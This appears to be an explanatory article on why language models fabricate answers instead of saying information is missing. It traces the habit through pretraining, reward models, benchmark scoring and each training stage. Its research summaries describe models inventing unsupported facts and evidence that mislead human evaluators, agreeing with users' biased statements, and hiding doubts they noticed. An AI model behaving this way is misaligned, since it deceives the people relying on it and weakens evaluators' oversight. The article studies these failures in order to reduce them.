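# Getting language models to say when information is missing, and why their training makes them reluctant

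## What a gap is, and how a language model comes to answer

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. People use such models to answer questions about documents, the world and their own plans. A gap occurs when information needed for an answer is missing from the document, the user's request or what the model learned in training. The model can point out the gap, or it can make a specific, unsupported statement and present it as fact. The second response is fabrication, called hallucination in most of the literature.

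The following example is constructed. A company is deciding whether to keep its customer records with an outside supplier, and the supplier has sent a short security document:

> *Backups.* We back up customer data every night and keep each copy for 30 days at a second site.
>
> *Access control.* Staff sign in with two-factor authentication. Managers review access rights every three months.
>
> *Storage.* We keep all customer data in secure storage in our own data centres.

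An employee gives the document to a language model and asks, "Which encryption protects data at rest?" Data at rest is data stored on a disk or backup tape, as opposed to data moving across a network. The document doesn't specify an encryption method. "Secure storage" could just as well mean a locked room as encrypted disks.

| Kind of reply | Text of the reply | Cost to the employee |
|---|---|---|
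| Fabrication | "The supplier protects data at rest with AES-256 encryption." | An unsupported claim goes into the risk assessment, and nobody asks the supplier. |
| Flagged gap | "There is no encryption method in the document. It has the phrase 'secure storage' but no explanation of it. It does cover nightly backups and access control. Ask the supplier whether it encrypts stored data, and how." | One email and a wait for the answer. |
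| Blanket refusal | "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." | The employee does not learn that the document is incomplete, and loses the parts that the model could have answered. |

AES-256, the Advanced Encryption Standard with a 256-bit key, is so common that the fabricated reply looks right, and the supplier may actually use it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements, so the reply would not count as one if the guess were correct. That is a poor test for someone who has to rely on the document, because the employee has an unsupported claim either way. Fabrication is better defined as any specific statement that a model presents as fact without support, even if it turns out to be true.

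How a model presents an answer matters as much as what the answer contains. The reply "The document gives no method; many suppliers use AES-256, but I am assuming that here" contains the same technical term as the fabricated reply, but it leaves the employee much better off because it flags the assumption. *AgentHabit* (2026), a scheme for classifying how AI agents behave on everyday tasks, separates flagged assumptions from unflagged ones. It also has a category for leaving out the affected content without asking or explaining. If the employee had asked for a completed security questionnaire, the model might have dropped the row on encryption, which is easier to overlook than an outright refusal.

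### Four kinds of gap

Gaps differ in who could fill them, and the useful reply depends on who that is. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) made this point for documents much like the supplier's. Earlier work had treated all unanswerable questions alike. For this paper, legal experts looked for the causes behind all 573 unanswerable questions in its collection, because it might be useful for a system to treat different causes differently.

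In the encryption example, the gap is a fact missing from the document the model was given. Whoever wrote the document can fill it, but the model cannot, however much it has learned about computer security, because other suppliers' practices don't show what this one does. A good reply therefore identifies the missing fact, gives any related information the document does contain, and refers the reader to the supplier.

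The model does not know the answer to "When is Adam Kalai's birthday?" Kalai is one of the researchers behind OpenAI's work on hallucination. When OpenAI put the question to a widely used chatbot, the chatbot gave three different dates, all wrong. There is no document to check, and asking the user would be pointless because they don't know the date either. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) treats factual knowledge as a condition for a worthwhile clarifying question, so abstaining is better if the model would still lack the fact after the user explained.

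*Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) lists several causes of this sort of ignorance: events that took place after the developer collected the training data, obscure facts missing from that data, and matters that nobody knows, such as whether an unproved mathematical conjecture is true. For a recent event or an obscure fact, the model should admit that it does not know and suggest where to look. If nobody knows the answer, it should tell the user, who might otherwise waste time searching.

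A detail missing from the request is different, because the user usually has it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and who asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. The model can ask for the weight, or it can answer conditionally by explaining that the dose is 5 mg for each kilogram the dog weighs. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026), which deals with reasoning problems that lack a necessary premise, ranks both replies above a generic refusal. In the dog's case, "I don't know" would be true but nearly useless, because the model could calculate the dose once the owner gave the weight.

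Whether a request looks incomplete can depend on what the model has learned. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, give the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. Because the user didn't say which film they meant, the question has two correct answers, which makes it ambiguous in the world. A model that has learned about both films can detect the ambiguity and either ask which one the user means or give both names. A model that has learned only about the 2016 film has one answer available and no sign that anything is missing. Tang and colleagues call the number of correct answers a model can reach its model ambiguity, which is one for this second model.

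Finally, a question can rest on a false premise, an untrue or meaningless assumption. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" Leopards do not have wings, so no further detail from the user would help and no document contains the answer. The model has to correct the assumption, and may then answer a revised version of the question if there is one the user would plausibly want. A bare "I don't know" would be misleading because it suggests that winged leopards have a flying speed.

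A question can have more than one of these problems. Kirichenko and colleagues sort unanswerable questions into six scenarios and warn that the scenarios overlap. In the encryption example, the method is missing from the document, and the question also assumes that the supplier encrypts stored data. That may be true, but nothing in the document supports it. A reply that only said the method was missing would leave the assumption unquestioned, so the flagged reply in the table tells the employee to ask whether the supplier encrypts stored data as well as how.

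*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) describes failure in a way that fits all four kinds: a model that answers without enough information is answering a different question from the one the user asked. "AES-256" is a reasonable answer to "Which encryption do suppliers of this sort generally use?" A definite dose for the dog answers a question about a dog whose weight the model has made up. A speed for the winged leopard answers a question about an imaginary world. Readers can use this description to check a suspicious reply by looking for the question it would properly answer.

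### Abstention and safety refusal

A model abstains when it declines to give a definite answer because the information does not support one. Kirichenko and colleagues count "I don't know" as abstention, along with detailed replies that answer some parts of a question and mark the others as unanswerable. The flagged reply about encryption is an example of the second kind. Flagging is more specific than abstention because the reply has to identify which piece of information is missing or wrong and still answer whatever it can.

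Models also decline requests because an answer would do harm or break a rule, and the terminology for this is unsettled. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the subject, defines abstention as any refusal to answer a query, including refusals that protect safety, privacy or fairness. Von Recum and colleagues distinguish "cannot" refusals from "should not" refusals, and the distinction is worth keeping for work on gaps. Abstention in the narrower sense covers only "cannot" refusals.

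The wording of a reply often does not reveal whether the model is declining because the information is missing or because sharing it would be wrong. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built matched pairs of requests to study this resemblance. One of their templates asks how to find somebody's phone number. The model should decline if the person is fictional, because there is no number to find, and also if the person is real and the number is private, because giving it out would be wrong. The reply "I can't help you find that number" would fit both cases.

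One way to tell abstaining from refusing is to imagine that the model has the missing fact. If the supplier's document included the sentence "We encrypt all disks with AES-256", the model would no longer have a reason to abstain. But it would have just as much reason to refuse to share a private phone number if it were given the number.

A blanket refusal is unhelpful to the employee for the same reason. The document may lack the fact, but the refusal could just as well come from safety training that made the model wary of questions about security, or from a developer's instruction to avoid certain topics. If the fact is absent, the employee should write to the supplier, but they can't tell from the reply whether it is.

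### From predicting text to answering questions

The first stage of training a language model is pretraining. Developers run the model over enormous quantities of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. OpenAI points out that none of the statements in this text are labeled true or false; the model receives only examples of fluent language. What a model "knows" is whatever pretraining and later training have left in its parameters.

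Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text instead of answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training that follows pretraining, illustrates this with a question about France's capital. A base model might follow it with the same question about Germany, because the prompt could be the start of a list of questions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model the habit of answering. Developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers. The model still learns by predicting the next word, but now only from the answer in each pair. After SFT, a model asked for the capital of France answers that it is Paris.

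Imitation requires somebody to write or choose a good answer for every example, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) only requires people to judge which of two answers is better. Developers use many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. In the usual design, the difference between two scores gives the probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means about 73%. The language model then writes answers to a large set of requests, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers leave out the reward model and train on the comparisons directly, commonly with direct preference optimization (DPO). Both methods train the language model toward an estimate of what people prefer, and people do not always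 prefer the true answer.

When a program can check the answer to a task, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can do without the estimate. Lambert's example is the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A program extracts the final number from the model's reply and awards 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For computer code, the program runs the model's solution against a set of tests. Under such a scheme, "this cannot be determined" earns the same 0 as a wrong number, which is one reason training tends to favour answering.

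Real training is less orderly than this sequence. For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI used SFT, then trained a reward model, then used RLHF. By 2026, according to Lambert, leading models go through many rounds that combine these methods, and their developers do not publish the full details. Outsiders can seldom tell which stage gave a commercial model a particular habit. Open projects disclose more. The published recipe for Tülu 3, an open family of models, used about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs and some ten thousand prompts for RLVR.

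Training is over before the employee asks about encryption. The model then receives a single stretch of text, with markers showing where each part begins. The system prompt comes first and contains the developer's standing instructions. Developers use it to supply context, such as the date, and to correct behaviour they do not like. The supplier's document and the employee's question follow, and the model continues the text one token at a time. The system prompt changes only the text the model is continuing, not its parameters. Security documents very often have "AES-256" where this one has "secure storage", so "AES-256" is a likely continuation unless the training or the instructions make the model more likely to admit that the information is missing.

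## Why training rewards an answer over an admission

Pretraining can make a model fabricate even if every sentence in its training text is true. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala) proves this for one class of facts, and *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof to models that are asked questions and can reply "I don't know". Later training could in principle remove the habit, but the people whose preferences guide RLHF tend to mark down hesitant answers, and most tests of language models give "I don't know" the same score as a mistake.

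### Facts that appear only once

The proof covers models that predict well after training on a large but finite collection of text. Other models could avoid errors if they learned only from true text. A model could do so by replying "I don't know" to everything or by only reciting sentences from its training text, but it would then be bad at predicting new text, which is the skill pretraining improves. A perfect predictor would also make no errors, but it would need an unrealistic amount of text to learn from.

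The proof relies on a property called calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. For language models, the proof needs only a weak version: the statements to which a model assigns a fairly high probability must make up about the same share of its output as of real text. Pretraining tends to produce this match because, if the share were too large or too small, scaling those probabilities down or up would improve the model's predictions, and further training would make that adjustment.

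Birthdays follow no pattern, so knowing a thousand of them doesn't help in working out another. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of somebody's birthday, and 200 of these are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else in the text. Having so many one-off statements suggests that more text would keep introducing new people. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate the chance that the next birthday statement will be about somebody new, which is to use the share of one-off statements, here 20%.

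A model that imitates this text will therefore give a date for an unfamiliar person in about 20% of cases, because the text does. It has 365 dates to choose from and no reason to prefer one, so about 364 in every 365 of those dates are wrong, and nearly all of the 20% turns into errors. Kalai and colleagues call the share of training facts that appear exactly once the singleton rate. They prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

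> error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/*W* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

*W* is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, *N* is the number of training examples, and *δ* measures how far the model departs from calibration. With 364 wrong dates and a billion examples, the two middle terms are about half a percentage point each. If the singleton rate were 20%, a calibrated model would then get at least about 19% of birthdays wrong. Capital cities appear repeatedly in the training text, so their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

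Adding honest admissions to the training text does not remove the problem. The singleton rate already excludes cases where the text has "I don't know" in place of an answer. A model trained on such admissions will still give dates about as often as they appear in the text, and the same holds for the admissions.

Birthdays are an extreme case of a more general result. It concerns a pile of statements, half of them true sentences from the training text and half of them errors picked at random. We can use the language model to sort the pile by counting a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of errors in the model's own output is at least about twice its error rate at sorting. The factor of two arises because errors make up only half of the pile. Each error wrongly counted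 as valid adds 1/(2*E*) to the sorting error rate, but the model produces that error with a probability of more than 1/*E*. True statements that the model rejects also imply errors in its output. Improbable statements make up as large a share of a calibrated model's output as they do of real text, and there are too few true ones to account for that share, so the rest must be errors.

A model can easily sort good statements from bad ones when a pattern separates them, as in spelling, but not when there is no pattern to learn, as with strangers' birthdays. Sorting can also fail because the model represents the subject badly. OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The question contains all the information needed to answer it, but the model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens. A related model that spelled the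 word out first gave the right answer, 1.

Poor representation may also explain why models have often invented books and articles. The singleton rate does not explain this well-known kind of fabrication, because authors publicise their work and a real title usually appears in several places. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that one would expect few singletons here, and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. The singleton rate is a lower bound on the error rate, and other causes can push errors well above it.

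The encryption example fits the theory only loosely. The proof for birthdays assumes that every possible answer is equally likely, but AES-256 is far more common than its alternatives. A model that always answered "AES-256" would often be right about the supplier, so few of its fabrications would count as errors under the proof. The example and the theory also differ in what counts as a fact. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out that Kalai and Vempala's original framework has no notion of truth beyond the documents a model learns from. Under that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate only when it produced statements that are not in Wikipedia. The employee needs the answer to be supported by the one document the supplier sent, which is a stricter standard.

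More important, the proof covers only base models. OpenAI describes a simple program that never hallucinates. It looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The program would be terrible at predicting text, but that wouldn't matter to its users. Developers can likewise give up some calibration after pretraining in exchange for fewer false statements. Pretraining therefore explains how models acquire the habit of supplying an answer, but not why finished models still have it.

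### What raters and reward models prefer

RLHF moves a model toward whatever people prefer, so a bias against hesitant answers would pass into the model. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found this bias in a publicly released reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They had it score answers, in 30 common phrasings, to questions about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03, emphatic ones like "I'm 100% certain it's" averaged 0.82, and hedged ones like "I'm not sure, maybe it's" averaged −1.86. Under the usual conversion of scores into preferences, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged statements means that a person would prefer the plain one about 99.7% of the time.

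Hedging about a capital city could reasonably count as a fault, since the fact is easy to check. But the reward model had learned from comparisons on many subjects, and Zhou and colleagues then examined four of the datasets behind it. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that lost a comparison and 4.47% of those that won. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in the losing texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Raters therefore favoured plain statements over both hedged and emphatic ones.

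The gap in reward scores is enormous compared with the small differences in the human data. The reward model may have amplified a mild preference, or hedging may stand out more in a one-line answer than in a long text. The human data also don't separate hedging from the quality of the content. Writers who hedge tend to know less, so raters may have rejected some hedged texts because the content was worse.

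Plain statements matter because readers take them as confident. In a game designed by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people saw difficult questions about capitals, along with the opening words of an imaginary AI agent's answer, and could either rely on the agent or look the answer up. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when the opening was plain, about as often as when it was emphatic. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. An employee can therefore believe the claim that a supplier "protects data at rest with AES-256 encryption" without seeing the word "certainly".

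In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models prefer confidence even when the answers are identical. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is better than the other. They then had reward models choose between two copies of the same answer, one with a high confidence score drawn at random from 7 to 10 and one with a low score drawn from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently favoured the high-confidence copy, for both the better and the worse answers. The same happened with a model trained by DPO.

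In another comparison, Leng and colleagues gave the worse answer high confidence and the better answer low confidence. Without scores, the reward models had been good at picking the better answer, but now they chose the worse one much more often. A stated number could offset part of the difference in quality. This is stronger evidence than the human datasets provide, because only the number had changed. However, the format is artificial, since few people ask a chatbot for a confidence score out of ten.

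Neither of these experiments shows what happens when a model trains on such rewards and people then judge its answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks. The first used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. A small open model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, had to choose between two answers to each question and argue for its choice. The researchers trained two versions of it with RLHF, one using a reward model built from human judgments of this same kind of task and the other using a reward model built from general chatbot preferences. They then hired 35 evaluators, who had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct.

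The second task was programming. The training reward came from passing the two simplest tests for each problem, not from people. The researchers chose these tests to imitate the quick checks that human evaluators make. Ten students then had ten minutes to judge each program.

| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before RLHF | After RLHF |
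|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators judged 58.5% of the answers wrongly after training, up from 42.9%, which is worse than chance on a question with two options. They used the full three minutes both times, so they weren't putting in less effort, but the model's arguments had changed. Before RLHF, the model often contradicted itself or invented evidence that had nothing to do with its answer. After RLHF, it still invented evidence, but the evidence was relevant and sounded authoritative. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

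Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, which the other rewards only approximated. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. The harm therefore came from rewarding approval when approval was a poor guide to the truth, not from reinforcement learning itself.

Zhou and colleagues tested commercial models from 2023, and the other two teams trained open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Training methods have changed since then, so the numbers above are not estimates for current systems. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examines the underlying problem with a mathematical model rather than new measurements of raters. In the model, an agent learns from feedback but cannot represent the difference between approval and accuracy. The feedback depends on the agent's own answers, so it can keep confirming the agent's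 mistaken view. Depending on the rewards, the agent may settle into bad behaviour or swing back and forth. The paper also reports patterns of this kind in experiments with six families of models, including small versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. The theory offers a reason why such habits could persist in newer models, but it assumes the confusion between approval and accuracy that Zhou, Leng and Wen set out to measure.

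### Tests that give nothing for "I don't know"

Developers also judge models by benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with a scoring rule. The usual rule gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, so a model gets the highest average score by always guessing when it doesn't know the answer.

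Kalai and colleagues state this as a general result. Whatever a test-taker believes about the correct answer, at least one answer has some chance of scoring. An admission of ignorance has none, so it can't be the best choice. The proof is trivial, but the result holds for every level of confidence and for models of any design. It also applies to models that can search the web, because when the search finds nothing, a guess still has a better chance of scoring than an admission.

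Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both know the answers to 60 and would have a 10% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64% |
| Abstains when it doesn't know | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% |

The two models have the same knowledge, but the one that guesses scores four points higher, and the headline score does not show its 36 false statements.

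On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined to answer 2.6%. The newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. Accuracy alone favors o4-mini, even though it made more than three times as many errors. When the models did answer, GPT-5-mini was right about 43% of the time and o4-mini about 21%.

To see how common this scoring is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA for science questions, SWE-bench for software repairs and Humanity's Last Exam for expert knowledge. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that does not help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some faults, which may include hallucinations.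 An admission could therefore score below a partly fabricated answer. OpenAI's guidance for its models more sensibly ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one.

Benchmark scores influence a model through its developers, who try different training data and methods and keep what scores best. Kalai and colleagues showed how this could work against honesty. They added a simple safeguard to four leading models, having each model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. Errors fell in all four, but so did accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. The connection is more direct in RLVR, where a right-or-wrong score can itself be the training reward.

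The arithmetic behind the incentive is certain, and the review shows that the incentive was widespread among the best-known tests. But neither shows how much of the fabrication in any particular model comes from developers trying to raise those scores. Developers can resist the pressure, as GPT-5-mini's developer did by accepting lower accuracy on SimpleQA in return for far fewer errors.

The incentive also depends on which questions are in the test. Under right-or-wrong scoring, a wrong answer and an admission both earn 0, so guessing scores better only because some guesses are right. If a test includes questions with no answer and the answer key says so, an admission earns the full point. One question in BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, describes a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene of a bombing and asks which of them probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that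 nobody can tell. A training set could treat the supplier's document in the same way, with "the document does not specify a method" as the correct answer to the question about encryption. If every document in the set contains the answer to every question about it, a model trained on that set never earns anything by reporting a gap.

### Does RLHF cause fabrication?

Pretraining already produces fabrication, and the model that Wen and colleagues studied was inventing evidence before it had any RLHF. RLHF then made the model more persuasive. This is evidence against the simplest version of a popular explanation, that models fabricate because RLHF taught them to please people.

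There is also evidence that RLHF helps. Kalai and colleagues list it among the effective remedies for hallucination, citing OpenAI's work on InstructGPT. OpenAI's preprint of the same research gives conspiracy theories and common misconceptions as examples of falsehoods that RLHF and DPO have reduced. Models copy these errors from their training text, and a reasonably informed rater can recognise them.

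The two bodies of evidence may be consistent because RLHF makes falsehoods rarer when raters can spot them and mark them down. When raters can't, they have to judge an answer by how it sounds, so RLHF makes answers sound better. The evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had three minutes and a passage of several thousand words. In that time, a rater given the supplier's three short paragraphs would notice that they don't mention AES-256, but a rater given an 80-page security manual probably would not, and might prefer the fabricated reply because it is definite. This explanation remains an inference, since no single experiment described here varied how easily raters could check the answer.

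The team behind the theory has described later training as both a remedy for hallucination and a cause of it. According to a summary of Santosh Vempala's talk on the OpenAI paper, training after the base model makes hallucination worse because it penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error, which destroys calibration. The objection is to the scoring, so it would apply to any training that scored answers this way. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were indeed well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. But that loss alone doesn't show that hallucination got worse, because by Kalai and colleagues' theorem, a model that stopped fabricating would also have to lose calibration in the sense their proof uses.

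A reward can also be made to favour candour. Leng and colleagues gave their reward model further training on answers with attached confidence scores, teaching it to prefer high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. Afterwards it preferred the low-confidence copy of a worse answer, which reversed its earlier bias, and it was about as good as before at choosing between answers without scores. They also tried a method that leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward during training:

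> adjusted reward = *r* + 2 × (*r* − average) × (*c* − 0.5)

In this formula, *r* is the score for the answer with its confidence statement removed, the average is a running average of recent scores, and *c* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point below average, the model loses a further 0.8 points for stating a confidence of 0.9 and gains 0.8 for stating 0.1. For an answer one point above average, the effects are reversed. Both methods brought stated confidence closer to actual accuracy than ordinary RLHF did, without reducing accuracy. The method still depends on the reward model telling good answers from bad ones, so a fabrication that scored above average would score even higher if the model stated high confidence in it.

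Whether training favours confident answers therefore depends on how the reward is designed. The reward models that Zhou and Leng examined favoured answers that sounded sure, and the one that Leng's team corrected did so much less. There is only indirect evidence on whether reward models prefer a fabricated answer to an honest report that information is missing. Zhou and colleagues compared ways of phrasing an answer, and Leng and colleagues compared confidence scores attached to an answer. In the question-answering experiment by Wen and colleagues, the model had to choose between two options and could not abstain.

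Flagging a gap is also different from hedging. "I'm not sure, maybe it's AES-256" is a hesitant answer, and these results suggest that a reward model of that period would have marked it down. "There is no encryption method in the document" is a plain statement about the document, in the style that scored highest, so a reward model could give the first reply a low score and the second a high one. A developer with access to a reward model can check by giving it the document and the question, then comparing its scores for the flagged reply and the fabricated one.

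## Which training stages make it worse, and which repair it

The Tülu 3 release includes a copy of the model after each training stage, so anyone can give every copy the same unanswerable questions and see where the replies change. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with AbstentionBench. SFT did the most damage when the context lacked a necessary detail, as in the employee's case. Preference training mostly helped, but RLVR made abstention worse again.

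### What AbstentionBench measures

Kirichenko and colleagues started from 82 existing datasets about abstention, refusal and uncertainty, and kept 17. They made three more from well-known mathematics and science tests. Whenever a problem gave background before its final question, they kept the original and added a copy without the background. For example, a problem about a shop that sells 40 loaves in the morning and 25 in the afternoon would become "How many loaves did the shop sell in total?" The benchmark has 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, plus answerable ones to catch models that abstain too readily. They tested 20 models on it, including GPT-4o, o1 and several sizes of Llama.

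The benchmark's six scenarios include three of the gaps described earlier: questions nobody can answer, false premises, and requests whose intent is unclear. Two more cover subjective questions and questions whose answers have changed since the model's training. In the sixth, the context lacks a detail needed to answer the question. The encryption question is in this last group, and so is SQuAD 2.0, a large set of questions about short passages that don't always contain the answer.

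The main score is abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains or flags the problem. A small language model judges whether each reply counts. Its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models don't mean much. Because a model could get perfect recall by abstaining on everything, there is a second score, precision, which is the share of abstentions that were warranted. Precision was generally high, and the models' usual mistake was answering when they should have abstained.

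Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to close to zero on MediQ, a medical dataset in which details about the patient are missing. Size made almost no difference. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had about the same average recall. More accurate models weren't reliably better at abstaining either. On FreshQA, where the correct answer had changed since training, they tended to abstain less. If neither size nor accuracy explains the differences, training is the obvious place to look.

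### What changed at each stage

The Tülu 3 models start from a Llama 3.1 base model and go through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. In most scenarios, abstention recall and accuracy on answerable questions both rose during SFT and DPO. The exception was missing context, where recall fell sharply during SFT and the trained model was worse at abstaining than the base model.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the drop comes from the SFT examples. Open collections seem to contain few prompts that lack a necessary detail, and a model trained almost entirely on complete prompts learns to follow a question with a definite answer. They suggest adding incomplete prompts to the SFT data. Part of the drop could also come from the scoring, because a base model often rambles without reaching an answer, and the judging model may count that as abstention. This would exaggerate the harm from SFT, but it can't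 explain what happened later, when every version of the model was answering normally.

RLVR then reduced recall. Tülu's RLVR rewarded correct mathematics and following instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The larger, 70-billion-parameter Tülu model showed consistent results.

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) also tested models after each stage, but for truthfulness instead of abstention. The researchers used four small models, with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, and about 100,000 pairs of responses in which people had marked the better one. They first trained each model with SFT on the preferred responses, then trained one copy with a reward model and another with DPO. They tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 multiple-choice questions on subjects where people often hold false beliefs. Accuracy fell by an average of 25% across the models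 and both methods, and SFT contributed the most to the decline.

Li and colleagues also showed the models biased statements about groups of people and asked whether they agreed. The rate of agreement rose from below 40% to above 80%, and SFT accounted for most of the increase. The researchers attribute this to data meant to encourage helpfulness, which makes a model more inclined to go along with whatever the user says. A model with that inclination would also tend to accept a false premise in a question.

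These comparisons contradict the claim that RLHF alone makes models reluctant to admit that information is missing. In Tülu 3, training on preference data improved abstention in most scenarios, while imitation and automatically checked rewards reduced it. In the smaller models, most of the decline in truthfulness occurred before a reward model was used.

But these results don't rule out human preferences as a cause. Tülu's preference stage used DPO with judgements from a language model, so it is weak evidence about human raters or about the reward models that Zhou and Leng found to favour confident answers. The SFT examples used by Li and colleagues were responses that people had chosen over others. If people prefer confident answers, a model can learn that preference by imitating the chosen responses, without reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues also count SFT as the first step of RLHF,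 so whether their result rules out RLHF as a cause depends partly on whether the term includes SFT.

A better explanation is that the effect of each stage depends on its data and scoring. SFT on problems that include all the necessary information teaches a model to give a solution, and RLVR teaches it to give an answer when "cannot be determined" never appears in the answer key. The same stage can therefore have opposite effects. SFT improved Tülu's abstention on most kinds of questions, presumably because its examples included good replies to those kinds.

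### Reasoning models and invented context

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they reply, with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average. They abstained less even on mathematics and science questions, where these models are strongest.

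The models often made up whatever the question left out. Given the bakery problem, a model that does this would invent the morning and afternoon sales, add them and report the total. The correct arithmetic would make the reply more convincing than a careless guess.

Giving s1.1 more room to reason did not make it better at recognizing missing information. Its reasoning was cut off at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens, and it was then forced to answer. As the limit rose, accuracy on answerable questions improved, but the share of incomplete problems it identified stayed flat on one dataset and fell on another. DeepSeek R1 Distill showed the same trend. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed, and OpenAI doesn't disclose what the model's reasoning-effort setting changes.

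These findings are only indirect evidence against RLVR, because both models learned to reason through SFT, by imitating worked solutions from stronger reasoning models. Their habit of always finishing with an answer may have come from teacher models trained with RLVR, or from a set of solutions that all ended in an answer. The Tülu comparison is a more direct test, because RLVR was the only difference between the two copies of the model.

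The models often expressed doubt in their working and then gave a definite answer anyway. When the judging model could read the working as well as the reply, it found more uncertainty, including on questions that had answers. s1.1 in particular had learned to write "Wait" and criticise its own steps, whether or not anything was wrong. Doubt in the working is therefore an unreliable sign that a question is unanswerable, though it does suggest that some of these models detected a problem and didn't report it to the user. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models.

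### Paying for "I don't know"

If models learn the habit from how they are scored, different scoring should be able to change it. The easiest way to try this is to state a new scoring rule in the prompt. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested this on 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The prompt contained an instruction to maximise the expected score and a scoring rule: 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer.

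Let *p* be the probability that the model's answer is correct and *λ* the penalty. The expected score for answering is

> *p* − *λ*(1 − *p*)

The expected score for answering is above zero only if *p*, the model's chance of being right, is greater than *λ*/(1 + *λ*), where *λ* is the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, a model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 25 the threshold is about 96%, and with a penalty of 100 it is about 99%.

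The penalty rarely led the models to abstain. They never abstained in roughly 70,000 replies to MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions from medical exams, even though "I don't know" was a listed option. They got between 6% and 36% of these questions wrong. With a penalty of 25 per wrong answer, even a 6% error rate gives an average score of about −0.56 per question, so the best model would have scored higher by declining the whole exam. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the models almost never abstained at any penalty.

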